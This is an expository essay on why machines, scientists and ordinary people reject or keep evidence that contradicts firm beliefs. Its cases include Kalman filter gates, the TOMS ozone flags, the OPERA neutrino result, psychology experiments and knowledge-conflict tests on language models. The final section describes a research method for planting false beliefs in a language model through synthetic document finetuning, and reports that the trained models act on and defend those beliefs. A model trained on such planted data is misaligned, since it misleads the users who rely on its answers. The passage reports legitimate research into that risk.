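More sensors would help only against some faults. With five sensors and a reliable device to compare them, three good ones can outvote any two bad ones. PBL, on the pilots' forum, insisted that seven are needed, citing a well-known result in computer science by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. That result applies to a harder problem, in which computers must agree even though a faulty part may send different values to each of them. Neither five nor seven sensors would have protected flight 888T if the same hose had soaked most of them. The discrepancy in the aircraft's weight was better evidence, because it came from comparing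 the sensors with a calculation that did not depend on them.

### Weighing a reading against a prediction

A machine with only one sensor can compare each reading with its own prediction. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates a quantity such as temperature and keeps a variance, *P*, that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Another variance, *R*, measures the sensor's typical error. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

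gain = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − old estimate)

If *P* and *R* are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the reading. If *P* is 0.01 and *R* is 1, the gain is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, so the estimate moves about 1% of the way. A controller that estimated the air at 15 °C and then read 4 °C would lower its estimate only to 14.89 °C.

Many designers add a gate, which rejects surprising readings. The filter divides the gap between the reading and the estimate by the square root of *P* + *R*, the typical size of such gaps, and ignores the reading if the result exceeds a limit, often 3. The gap of 11 degrees is about 11 times the typical size, so the controller would ignore the reading and keep its estimate at 15. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the variances are right, a limit of 3 rejects only about one good reading in 370.

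*P* can become much too small. Each accepted reading reduces it, because the filter multiplies *P* by (1 − gain). Suppose a designer assumes that the greenhouse temperature never changes. If *P* and *R* both start at 1, only 99 readings are enough to bring *P* down to 0.01. Then the air begins to cool by 0.1 °C between readings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the thermometer is exactly right each time.

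| Readings since cooling began | Air | Estimate without a gate | Estimate with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 34 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

At the thirty-fifth reading, the gap exceeds the limit. The gated filter rejects that reading and every later one, so its estimate can no longer change. After 100 readings the estimate is wrong by more than 9 degrees, although the filter's variance implies a typical error of less than a tenth of a degree. Engineers call this divergence. It can also happen without a gate, but here the gate makes it permanent.

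The usual remedy is to add a little to *P* before each reading, to allow for changes that the model leaves out. If the designer adds 0.01 each time, the gain settles at nearly 10%, the estimate trails the air temperature by about 1 °C, and the filter rejects no readings in this example. Another remedy is to give old readings less weight. The designer can also have the filter count consecutive rejections. A filter expected to reject one good reading in 370 should reject two in a row only about once in 137,000 pairs, so after several in a row it can widen its gate or start again from recent readings.

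An unrevisable belief corresponds to a *P* of 0 that nothing can increase. The gain is then 0 ÷ (0 + *R*) = 0, so no measurement changes the estimate. Although the controller could not use a count of rejected readings, keeping one would still be worthwhile because the owner could use it.

### The low ozone readings at NASA

Designers can also set a fixed range and treat anything outside it as suspect. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, carried an instrument called TOMS that measured the ozone layer. Many scientists and textbooks have repeated the story that NASA would have been first to discover the ozone hole over Antarctica if its computers had not thrown away the low TOMS readings as errors.

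The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story and received a reply from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. He printed the letter in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters explained that the software flagged doubtful values rather than simply discarding them, and that these included any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. A hundred units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea level. Nobody had reported a reliable value below 180 before 1983.

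Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add a technical reason. The program calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It had no reliable way to process values far outside that range. NASA was also about nine months behind, so the team did not process the October 1983 readings until the following June (July in McPeters's earlier account).

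The team noticed a sudden rise in flagged data within hours. They first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. RealClimate (2017), a climate science website that reconstructed these events, points out that values outside the polar region looked normal, which is hard to explain if the sensor was broken.

They then looked for an independent measurement, as careful investigators should. The South Pole station had a ground instrument they had long trusted, and it read about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. But the ground measurements were wrong because the instrument's operators had used the wrong wavelengths. British scientists at Halley Bay were also recording low values, but their station did not send its data to the international archive. In October 1983 one of those scientists, Jonathan Shanklin, had written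 to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm his readings. That centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that his question reached the team that did.

New data from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite readings, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference. The British scientists published first, in May 1985, and NASA showed its map of the ozone hole that August.

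Software did mark the readings as suspect, as the popular story says, but no one threw them away, and NASA's scientists found them before the British paper came out. McPeters traced the popular story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. NASA's scientists had an obvious interest in correcting the story, and McPeters admitted that this was hard to do "without appearing defensive". But two facts support their account. They submitted their summary five months before the British paper appeared, and other researchers retracted the faulty South Pole data in print in 1986.

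The flag worked correctly because it drew attention to the readings without deleting them. Once the team believed the low values, they extended the standard profiles below 200 units and reprocessed the data. The resulting maps were close to later, more accurate ones. If the software had replaced low values with 180, the readings would have been of little use by the time the South Pole error was found.

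### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN in Switzerland to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy in about 60 billionths of a second less than light would have taken. The statistics were strong enough to rule out chance. The team had spent months looking for a mistake without finding one, and published the result so that others could look too.

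Most physicists refused to believe it, though none of them could yet say what was wrong. They had good grounds apart from loyalty to relativity. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star had reached Earth within hours of its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. If they had been faster than light by the proportion that OPERA reported, about one part in 40,000, they would have arrived some four years early. (This was not quite a refutation, since OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy.)

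In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out the possibility that they had misjudged when the neutrinos in each long pulse set out, but the new run used the same timing equipment. In early 2012 they found a loose fibre-optic cable in that equipment, which had made the neutrinos appear to arrive early, and a clock fault with a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Repeating the test with the same cable had given little protection against error, just as a second frozen sensor had on flight 888T. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own detector, measured a speed consistent with that of light, and by June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed on this.

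### The unseen planets Neptune and Vulcan

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus. He could not fit a single orbit to both the recent observations and those from before 1781, when astronomers had recorded the planet without realising what it was, so he left out the older ones as probably inaccurate. Within a few years Uranus was straying from his tables, and errors in the old observations could not explain this because the tables did not use them.

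Urbain Le Verrier kept both Newton's law of gravity and the observations of Uranus, and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position, on his first night of searching.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same defence for Mercury, proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's law predicted. The modern figure for the difference is 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Searches during eclipses never confirmed the reported sightings of Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein's theory accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

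The Neptune hypothesis counted as progress by Lakatos's standard, but the Vulcan hypothesis also made a prediction, and Le Verrier could not have told from its form that it would fail. He and his colleagues had to search for the planet to find out. But they kept the unexplained figure for Mercury's orbit on record instead of adjusting it to fit Newton's law, so Einstein could test his theory against it more than half a century later.

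### What separated the harmless rejections from the harmful ones

| Case | What people or machines set aside | Independent check | Was it still available? | Was the decision reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 888T | A correct sensor | A weight warning, which the crew missed | Not to the crew | No |
| A321, 2014 | A correct sensor | Technicians compared all three values | Yes, sent automatically | In effect, after 54 minutes |
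| Ozone | Correct low values, treated as doubtful | The South Pole station, itself wrong at first | Yes, with a flag | Within months |
| OPERA | A false early arrival | Inspection of the cable, and other detectors | Yes, published | No need |
| Uranus | Old observations | New observations | Yes, in old records | Within about 25 years |
| Mercury | The possibility that Newton's law was wrong | Searches for Vulcan | Yes, as an unexplained figure | After 56 years |

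In every case that people later corrected, they still had the conflicting evidence. A second source was less reliable protection, because it can share the fault, as OPERA's repeat run did, or have its own, as the South Pole instrument did. The time available also mattered, since the ozone team could wait for another season's data but the crew of flight 888T had about a minute.

These cases don't show how often machines or scientists reject good readings, because people wrote about them only after they ended in deaths, embarrassment or a discovery. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year. If only one in a thousand was bad, it would have produced 50,000 bad readings annually, and nobody writes a history of bad readings that were correctly flagged. Estimating how well a rejection rule works requires data on all the rejections, right and wrong. The BFU wanted such figures for angle-of-attack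 sensors. It obtained analyses from several sources of how often sensors had stuck in flight, but the methods differed and the investigators did not fully know how each analysis worked. Laboratory studies of how people treat anomalous data partly avoid the problem because the researchers choose the evidence beforehand.

### Rejecting a result openly

In a 2007 essay, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that someone who trusts a well-supported theory more than a new experiment, as OPERA's critics did, should say "I defy the data". This means admitting that the result counts against the theory, and predicting that it will not hold up when others repeat the experiment. The person need not identify the mistake, and should not pretend that the theory predicted the result. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili did something very like this in 2011, when he promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television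 if OPERA turned out to be right.

Defying a result and explaining it away have different effects on other beliefs. A controller that explains away a reading by storing "the thermometer is faulty" stops using the thermometer, and may make bad decisions about its vents the following summer. If it defies the reading instead and stores "the display showed 4, the air is at least 10 °C, and the cause is unknown", it can keep using the thermometer with some caution, and the owner can see from its records that something needs an explanation.

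The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can defy one result after another. It works only if the person says what would change their mind and keeps count of the results they have defied. An agent with an unrevisable belief can follow part of the rule, since it can keep the reading and admit that it has no explanation. But it cannot sincerely offer to give up the belief if the result is confirmed, so someone else would have to set how many confirmations it takes before the agent stops making the decision.

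## How people respond to evidence against a firm belief

People rarely give up a firm belief at the first piece of evidence against it, but they protect it in different ways. Psychologists have studied these responses in classrooms, laboratories, opinion surveys, a flying-saucer group and psychiatric hospitals.

### Eight responses to anomalous data

Surprising demonstrations often fail to change science pupils' minds. To find out why, Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, collected examples of how people respond to conflicting data from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science. They sorted the responses into seven types, which differ in whether the person accepts the data as valid, whether they explain the data, and whether they change their theory.

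| Response | Accepts the data | Explains them | Changes the theory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | A girl who thinks mustard causes colds overlooks the cases where people ate mustard and stayed well |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | Students who think a bulb uses up current see equal readings on both sides of it, and say the apparatus is broken |
| Excluding | Yes or maybe | No | No | Children who think blocks balance at the middle call the unevenly weighted ones impossible to balance, and set them aside |
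| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | An undergraduate troubled by quantum mechanics expects physicists to solve the problem in 20 years |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | A child who expects one pan of a balance to sink sees both stay level, and says the weights are too light |
| Making a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly | An opponent of Galileo sees mountains on the moon, and decides that they lie inside a perfect sphere of clear crystal |
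| Changing theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three of 12 students stop thinking that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces |

People who reject data think the data are wrong, usually because of a faulty method, chance or fraud. People who reinterpret data accept them as correct but explain them in a way that fits the theory. The greenhouse controller rejects the 4 °C reading when it attributes the reading to a broken thermometer. It would be reinterpreting the reading if it accepted that the sensor was at 4 °C, but only because the sensor was resting against cold glass. Both responses explain the reading away. An agent with an unrevisable belief can use every response except changing that belief.

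Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested these categories in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and found that students' answers generally fitted them. They added an eighth category, in which a person says they are unsure whether the data are valid. The controller would respond this way if it stored the 4 and marked it as possibly wrong.

People often reject evidence against their beliefs for very little reason. Chinn and Brewer describe a chemistry class whose experiments gave correct results that contradicted what the students believed. Of the students, 45% said their data were wrong, and nearly half of that group could not name a specific mistake. In another study, researchers told people trying to discover a rule that any result had a 20% chance of being an error. The participants often dismissed results as errors when they contradicted their own guess.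 The physicist Richard Muller defended a similar habit among scientists. He estimated that anyone who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time.

People can make strange peripheral changes to their beliefs to protect a central one. In classes where more than half the students were creationists, 1% of students agreed before a three-week course on evolution that fossils were put on Earth intentionally to confuse humans, and 7% agreed afterwards. Chinn and Brewer think some of the creationists adopted this idea to protect their belief from the fossil evidence, although the survey could not show who had changed their mind or why.

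People do change theories when conditions favour it. Another teaching programme persuaded more than 70% of its adolescents in a single session to change their theory of what determines how much water an object displaces. Chinn and Brewer argue that change is more likely when the old theory is less entrenched, a good alternative is available, and the data are credible, unambiguous and of several kinds. Chinn and Brewer chose their examples to illustrate the categories, so the examples cannot show how common each response is.

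### Explaining a surprise about Tom W.

An experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky never published gives some idea of how often people invent an explanation. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, repeated it with 119 people and added two new stories. The original story went as follows:

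1. Participants read a description of a student, Tom W., based on psychological tests "of uncertain validity". It described him as intelligent, orderly and uncreative, with little sympathy for other people.
2. They ranked nine subjects by how likely Tom was to be studying each as a graduate.
3. They learned that he was in fact training to teach children with disabilities.
4. They explained in their own words how the description and the outcome fitted together.

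The simplest response available to participants was to say that the description was wrong, which the researchers counted as updating. They called an answer an "auxiliary hypothesis" if it kept the description and added something to it, such as that Tom had a hard time growing up and wants to help other children. One of the new stories was about people's social behaviour and the other was about a physical event.

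| Story | Blamed the first report | Added an auxiliary hypothesis | Could not reconcile the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (Tom W.) | 9 (8%) | 89 (75%) | 8 (7%) |
| Social | 51 (42%) | 57 (47%) | 15 (12%) |
| Physical | 73 (60%) | 42 (35%) | 6 (5%) |

Across the three stories, 37% of answers blamed the report. (The counts are slightly unreliable, since they add up to 106, 123 and 121 instead of 119, but the differences between the stories are much larger than these discrepancies.)

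Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that people blamed the report more readily in the physical story because beliefs about physical things matter less to their sense of identity. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Tom W. is a stranger to the people reading about him. A simpler explanation is that his story, unlike the greenhouse controller's situation, contains no real contradiction. An orderly, unsympathetic person can train as a teacher, and someone who suggests a motive for this may be reasoning well.

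In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of reports that did conflict, from sources presented as credible or doubtful. In one pair, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption, and a respected news outlet then refuted the accusation with evidence. Each participant read four pairs, one for each combination of credible and doubtful sources. Participants blamed the first report in 24% of cases and discounted the second in 18%. In 27% they invented an auxiliary hypothesis, although blaming a source would usually have been easier. They did this most often, in 11 of 29 cases, when the first report was doubtful and the second credible. The researchers found no effect of credibility on how often people invented hypotheses, but with so few participants they could have missed a sizeable one.

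Neither experiment involved firm beliefs, since participants had formed their beliefs minutes earlier. Even so, a striking number of people in the first experiment kept relying on a report they had reason to doubt.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Strong opinions affect how people judge evidence. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each read about two invented studies, one appearing to show that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both reported that they now held their original view more strongly. The researchers concluded that giving two opposing sides the same mixed evidence may increase their disagreement.

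*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, think of more objections to them, and then judge them to be weaker.

This may look unfair, but Bayes' rule allows part of it. Suppose a student is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks each study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study finds the truth, and a flawed one is equally likely to find either result. After reading one study on each side, she should still be 90% sure, because the two results cancel out exactly. But her opinion of the studies should change a great deal:

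| | Chance that the study is sound, before reading | After reading both |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 80% | 80% |
| Study that found none | 80% | 9% |

A student who started at 10% should rate the two studies the opposite way and still be at 10% afterward. Two people can therefore disagree sharply about which study is better while both reason correctly. On these assumptions, though, neither should become more certain, so the test of bias is whether their beliefs about the death penalty move further apart.

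Later research gives limited support for that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people judged essays by whether they agreed with them. They also found polarization in people's own reports of how much their views on capital punishment had changed, particularly among those with extreme views. A person who says their view has hardened may be mistaken, so comparing their answers from before and after reading the essays is a better measure. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Some of what looked like polarization came from people who had started out neutral and then formed a moderate opinion.

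### The backfire effect

A backfire effect is what psychologists call it when someone becomes more confident in a belief after reading evidence only against it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the best-known case in 2010. American conservatives who read that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more confident that such weapons had been found. Mandelbaum used findings like this to argue that people do not reason by Bayes' rule.

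In *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, Tappin and Gadsby (2019) point out that Nyhan and Reifler did not replicate the Iraq result in their own second experiment, and found no backfire over stem-cell research. A much larger study, Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired. Two other groups corrected false statements by Donald Trump and found that his supporters generally moved towards the correction.

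Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, chose conditions that should have made backfire likely. They asked 2,122 American adults about gun control shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. In another experiment, they adapted the 1979 death-penalty study, giving each participant two reports chosen at random from a set that included evidence for deterrence, evidence against it and neutral reports. One report against deterrence compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found higher murder rates in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Random assignment let the researchers compare similar people who had seen different evidence, which the 1979 design did not allow.

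Participants rated their belief that capital punishment reduces crime from 1 to 7. Each report against deterrence lowered the average rating by about 0.5 among conservatives and 0.2 among liberals. The closest thing to a backfire in the three experiments was a weak effect in the gun-control study, among people who said the issue mattered little to them. The theory predicts a backfire among people who care a lot about the issue, and the weak effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

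Evidence often changes a factual belief more than the opinion that belief seems to support. In the death-penalty experiment, each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' support for capital punishment by about 0.26, roughly half as much as it lowered their belief in deterrence. Tappin and Gadsby cite a French study in which supporters of Marine Le Pen accepted corrected facts about immigration but did not change their voting intentions accordingly. These people may have treated the factual claim as an auxiliary belief, one they could give up while keeping their underlying commitment. A researcher who measured only their factual beliefs would conclude that they were open-minded.

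These experiments measure averages, which can hide people whose beliefs never change. A group's average falls by half a point if everyone falls by half a point, but also if a quarter of the group falls by two points and the rest don't change. The results are good evidence that backfire is rare and that most political beliefs respond at least a little to evidence, but much weaker evidence about whether a minority treat some beliefs as unrevisable.

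### A prophecy that failed

Researchers seldom get to observe people who have built their lives around a belief when that belief fails. The social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter thought they had found such a case in the small group they describe in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). The group had formed around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said she received messages from beings on other planets. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer would rescue the believers. Some followers had given up jobs or possessions. Several people who joined the group were secretly observing it for the researchers.

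No saucer came, and according to the book, Martin received a message before dawn saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. The believers, who had mostly avoided publicity until then, began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts. Festinger and his colleagues explained this with what became the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce the conflict. Winning converts would help because a belief seems more credible if more people share it. They also reported that followers who spent the night alone were more likely to lose their faith than those who waited together.

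Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives of the researchers' papers. According to Kelly, the group had tried to win converts well before the flood was due. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the recruiting soon stopped and the group broke up. He also reports that the researchers influenced the group, with Riecken letting the believers treat him as a spiritual authority and another observer inventing psychic messages.

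The observers' interference may be the most serious problem, because it makes the case poor evidence even if every event in the book happened. In such a small group, a few observers who pretend to believe provide much of the social support that the theory says believers need. Kelly's conclusion that belief collapsed also needs some qualification. After the date passed and she lost her following, Martin went on reporting messages from higher beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she seems to have kept the belief that produced the prediction even though she gave up the prediction itself.

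Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many left the movement. Others decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check it, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The believers who explained the failure away survived as a movement, so historians have far more records of them than of those who gave up.

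### Delusions that people do not act on

Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. In 1911 the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who said they were emperors or popes but did ordinary chores on the ward without complaint. A patient may say that the staff are poisoning the food and then eat it. Bleuler compared this to double-entry bookkeeping, and psychiatrists now call it double bookkeeping. The person seems to keep one account of the world for the delusion and another for daily life.

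Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Some think the patient does not really believe the delusion and is closer to imagining it. If Helton is right that a belief must be able to respond to evidence, many delusions would also not count as beliefs. Others think the patient does believe the delusion but lacks a reason or the motivation to act. Someone who thinks the whole hospital is part of the plot may see no point in refusing lunch. The psychologist Louis Sass has argued that some patients experience the delusion as belonging to a separate, private reality, where the practical consequences of ordinary beliefs do not apply.

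The effect on useful action is similar to giving the greenhouse controller a separate rule to heat on any low reading. A person can hold a belief that no evidence affects and still eat, work and cross the road safely.

But this protection is unreliable. In a study of recently admitted patients, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely and colleagues (1993) found that about half had probably or definitely acted on a delusion, though seldom violently. People with the Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often do not look for the missing person, but a few attack the supposed impostor. Patients do not choose which situations a delusion will affect, and doctors cannot easily predict them.

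Acting on a delusion can keep a person from encountering evidence against it. The psychologist Daniel Freeman and colleagues have found that people who believe others intend to harm them commonly avoid the places or people they fear. When nothing bad happens, they can credit their precautions and take the outcome as support for the belief.

### Motive or reasoning

Two people may dismiss the same evidence for different reasons. One may have good grounds for the belief, so that an error in the evidence is more likely. The other may want the belief to be true, or need to hold it to stay in a group. Shaffer (2019), in *Explaining Evidence Denial as Motivated Pragmatically Rational Epistemic Irrationality*, illustrates the second case with three invented characters. One, Jane, belongs to a community that thinks vaccines cause autism. She knows that many good studies have found otherwise, and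 calls them a conspiracy by drug companies. In Shaffer's view, this is a poor way to find the truth but may serve her practical interests, because losing her friends would harm her more than being wrong does.

He predicts that people like Jane will drop the belief when its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, and recommends pointing out or creating social disadvantages to holding it. His characters illustrate the theory but do not test it. The recommendation is also risky, because such pressure works equally well on people whose unpopular beliefs are true. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025) argue in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality* that people resist change partly because revising one belief means revising others connected to it, which takes effort. This explanation would apply even to beliefs nobody cares about.

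Most of the classic experiments cannot separate these explanations. As Tappin and Gadsby point out, people with different loyalties usually also have different prior beliefs, and either could explain why they judge a study differently. Many experiments also measure only how convincing people find the evidence, and people can differ on that without reasoning badly, as in the death-penalty example. Tappin and Gadsby recommend measuring both what people believe beforehand and how sure they are, so that researchers can work out how far the evidence should move them. This would help, though people may find it hard to say how likely they think each possible result is.

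In *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating*, Kim, Park and Young propose using brain scans to help distinguish finding an innocent explanation for a friend's behaviour from ignoring it. If you see a friend take money from a tip jar, you could think worse of her, assume she was getting change for a dollar, or avoid thinking about it. The researchers regard the first two responses as compatible with good reasoning, but not the third. Because the second and third both leave your opinion of her unchanged, the researchers suggest looking at activity in brain regions that people use when thinking about other people's minds. They expect more activity there when someone works out an innocent explanation than when someone just dismisses what they saw. If the explanation is only a rationalisation, they expect the activity to come after the judgment. But a scan that shows someone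 thinking about a friend's motives would not show whether they weighed them fairly, and not thinking about weak evidence can be a sensible way to save effort.

Their account also suggests a test that doesn't require a scanner. If people explain away surprises because of a strong prior belief, they should do so for pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones. For example, they should look for a special reason both when a friend is extraordinarily generous and when she seems to steal, whereas someone motivated by loyalty would explain away only the apparent theft.

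The economist Michael Thaler found a particularly neat way to hold prior beliefs constant in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people for their best guess at a figure on a political topic such as crime, chosen so that they thought the true figure equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message saying that it was higher, or that it was lower. The message came from a source that always told the truth or from one that always said the opposite, with equal probability. Take the message "higher":

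- A truthful source sends it if the figure is higher, which the person gives a probability of 0.5.
- A lying source sends it if the figure is lower, which also has a probability of 0.5.

The design makes both messages equally surprising, so the message gives no information about which source sent it, and the person should put the chance of a truthful source at 50% whichever message arrives. Participants instead trusted the source more when the message suited their politics. A strong prior cannot explain this, because it would not make one message more surprising than the other. The main weakness of the design is that some people may report a guess that is not the midpoint of what they believe.

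Researchers can also change people's motive for answering without changing the evidence. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered some participants small payments for correct answers to factual questions. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. Some people had apparently been giving the answer that suited their party while knowing or suspecting that it was wrong. Researchers could easily mistake such survey answers for firm beliefs that resist evidence.

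These designs can detect a motive, but to find out whether a belief is unrevisable, researchers must keep adding evidence until the person changes their mind or the evidence runs out. David Redlawsk and colleagues (2010) came close to doing this in a simulated election, where they varied how much bad news voters read about a candidate they had chosen. A little bad news made voters like the candidate more, but enough of it turned them against the candidate. If the researchers had stopped after the first few items, it would have looked as if no evidence could change these voters' minds.

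## Experiments on language models given contradicting evidence

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of documents well. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model. If the training documents gave the wrong birthplace for a footballer, a user can paste in a correct biography, and the model may answer from it. The correction lasts only for that conversation, so the next user gets the old answer. The greenhouse controller would be in a similar position if an engineer could get it to drop its belief in the 10 °C minimum each night, but it started with the same belief again the next morning.

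The weights therefore set a model's initial belief, but its answer in a particular conversation can follow either that belief or the evidence it is given. Models are convenient to study because researchers can ask the same model the same question thousands of times with different evidence, which they cannot do with a person. They can also deliberately train a false belief into a model.

### Asking before and after a contradicting text

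Researchers call a clash between what a model learned in training and what its present input says a knowledge conflict. The standard test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no other text, and record its answer.
2. Give it a passage that contradicts that answer.
3. Ask the question again.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, ran this test on six models in ten languages. Their "stubborn rate" is how often a model that first answered a question correctly still does so after reading a false passage. Their "persuasion rate" is how often a model that first answered a question wrongly gets it right after reading a true passage. Despite the name, a high stubborn rate is good. A model that keeps its wrong answers would have a low persuasion rate.

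| Questions | Kept a right answer after a false passage | Corrected a wrong answer after a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA: 898 questions about names, such as the author of a book | 13.4% | 81.0% |
| StrategyQA: 1,000 yes-or-no questions that take several steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop | 28.4% | about 85% |

On PopQA, the models kept a correct answer in 13.4% of cases and gave it up in the rest. They accepted too much contradicting evidence, whereas an agent with an unrevisable belief rejects too much. But the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, and the prompt told the models to answer from the passage, which they could do without believing it. The result therefore reflects instruction-following as well as belief, and the test cannot separate the two.

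Zhao and colleagues think the models resisted more on StrategyQA because they relied on their own chains of reasoning. The yes-or-no format may also have contributed, since a model that guesses will keep a correct yes-or-no answer half the time but will almost never name the right author. In Icelandic, four of the six models were close to guessing, getting between 47% and 53% of the StrategyQA questions right without any passage. Models also differed widely. On the English version, Qwen3-80B kept its correct answer about half the time and Aya-Expanse-8B only 12% of the time.

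On questions about names, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected the models' mistakes better than passages in Chinese or Japanese, although the models had seen far more Chinese and Japanese in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models link names to their spelling in the Latin alphabet. If so, the models were responding to the script the evidence was written in, which has no bearing on whether the evidence is true.

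Wording has a similar influence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements about 3,462 facts, each in 19 forms. They counted a model as persuaded only if it then affirmed the false claim and denied the true one. For example, a model told that London is the capital of France had to affirm that claim and deny that Paris is the capital.

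The more persuasive forms included formal language, appeals to authority, commands to remember the claim, and the tone people use with small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). The least persuasive included "My brother believes the capital of France is London", statements with "might", and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France."

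Some of these differences are sensible, because a speaker who reports a brother's belief has not vouched for it, and an authority is usually more reliable than an unnamed source. But addressing a model as if it were a toddler adds no evidence. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, tended to adopt the user's claims less often.

### Training a false belief into a model

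In these tests, researchers had to take a model's beliefs as they found them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose the beliefs themselves. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, with invented research to support it.
2. A language model uses the description to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
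3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model on the mixture.

The experiment used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd, implanted one at a time in Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it usually survive challenge? | Could a strict internal test tell it from a true claim? |
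|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In two of five cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

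The researchers tested whether a model would use a claim as well as repeat it by setting tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked one model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, they asked another model to repair a trading program. It built the Fibonacci ratios into the code and cited the invented research as its reason.

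They then challenged the beliefs directly. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained models often argued back, using details from the invented documents.

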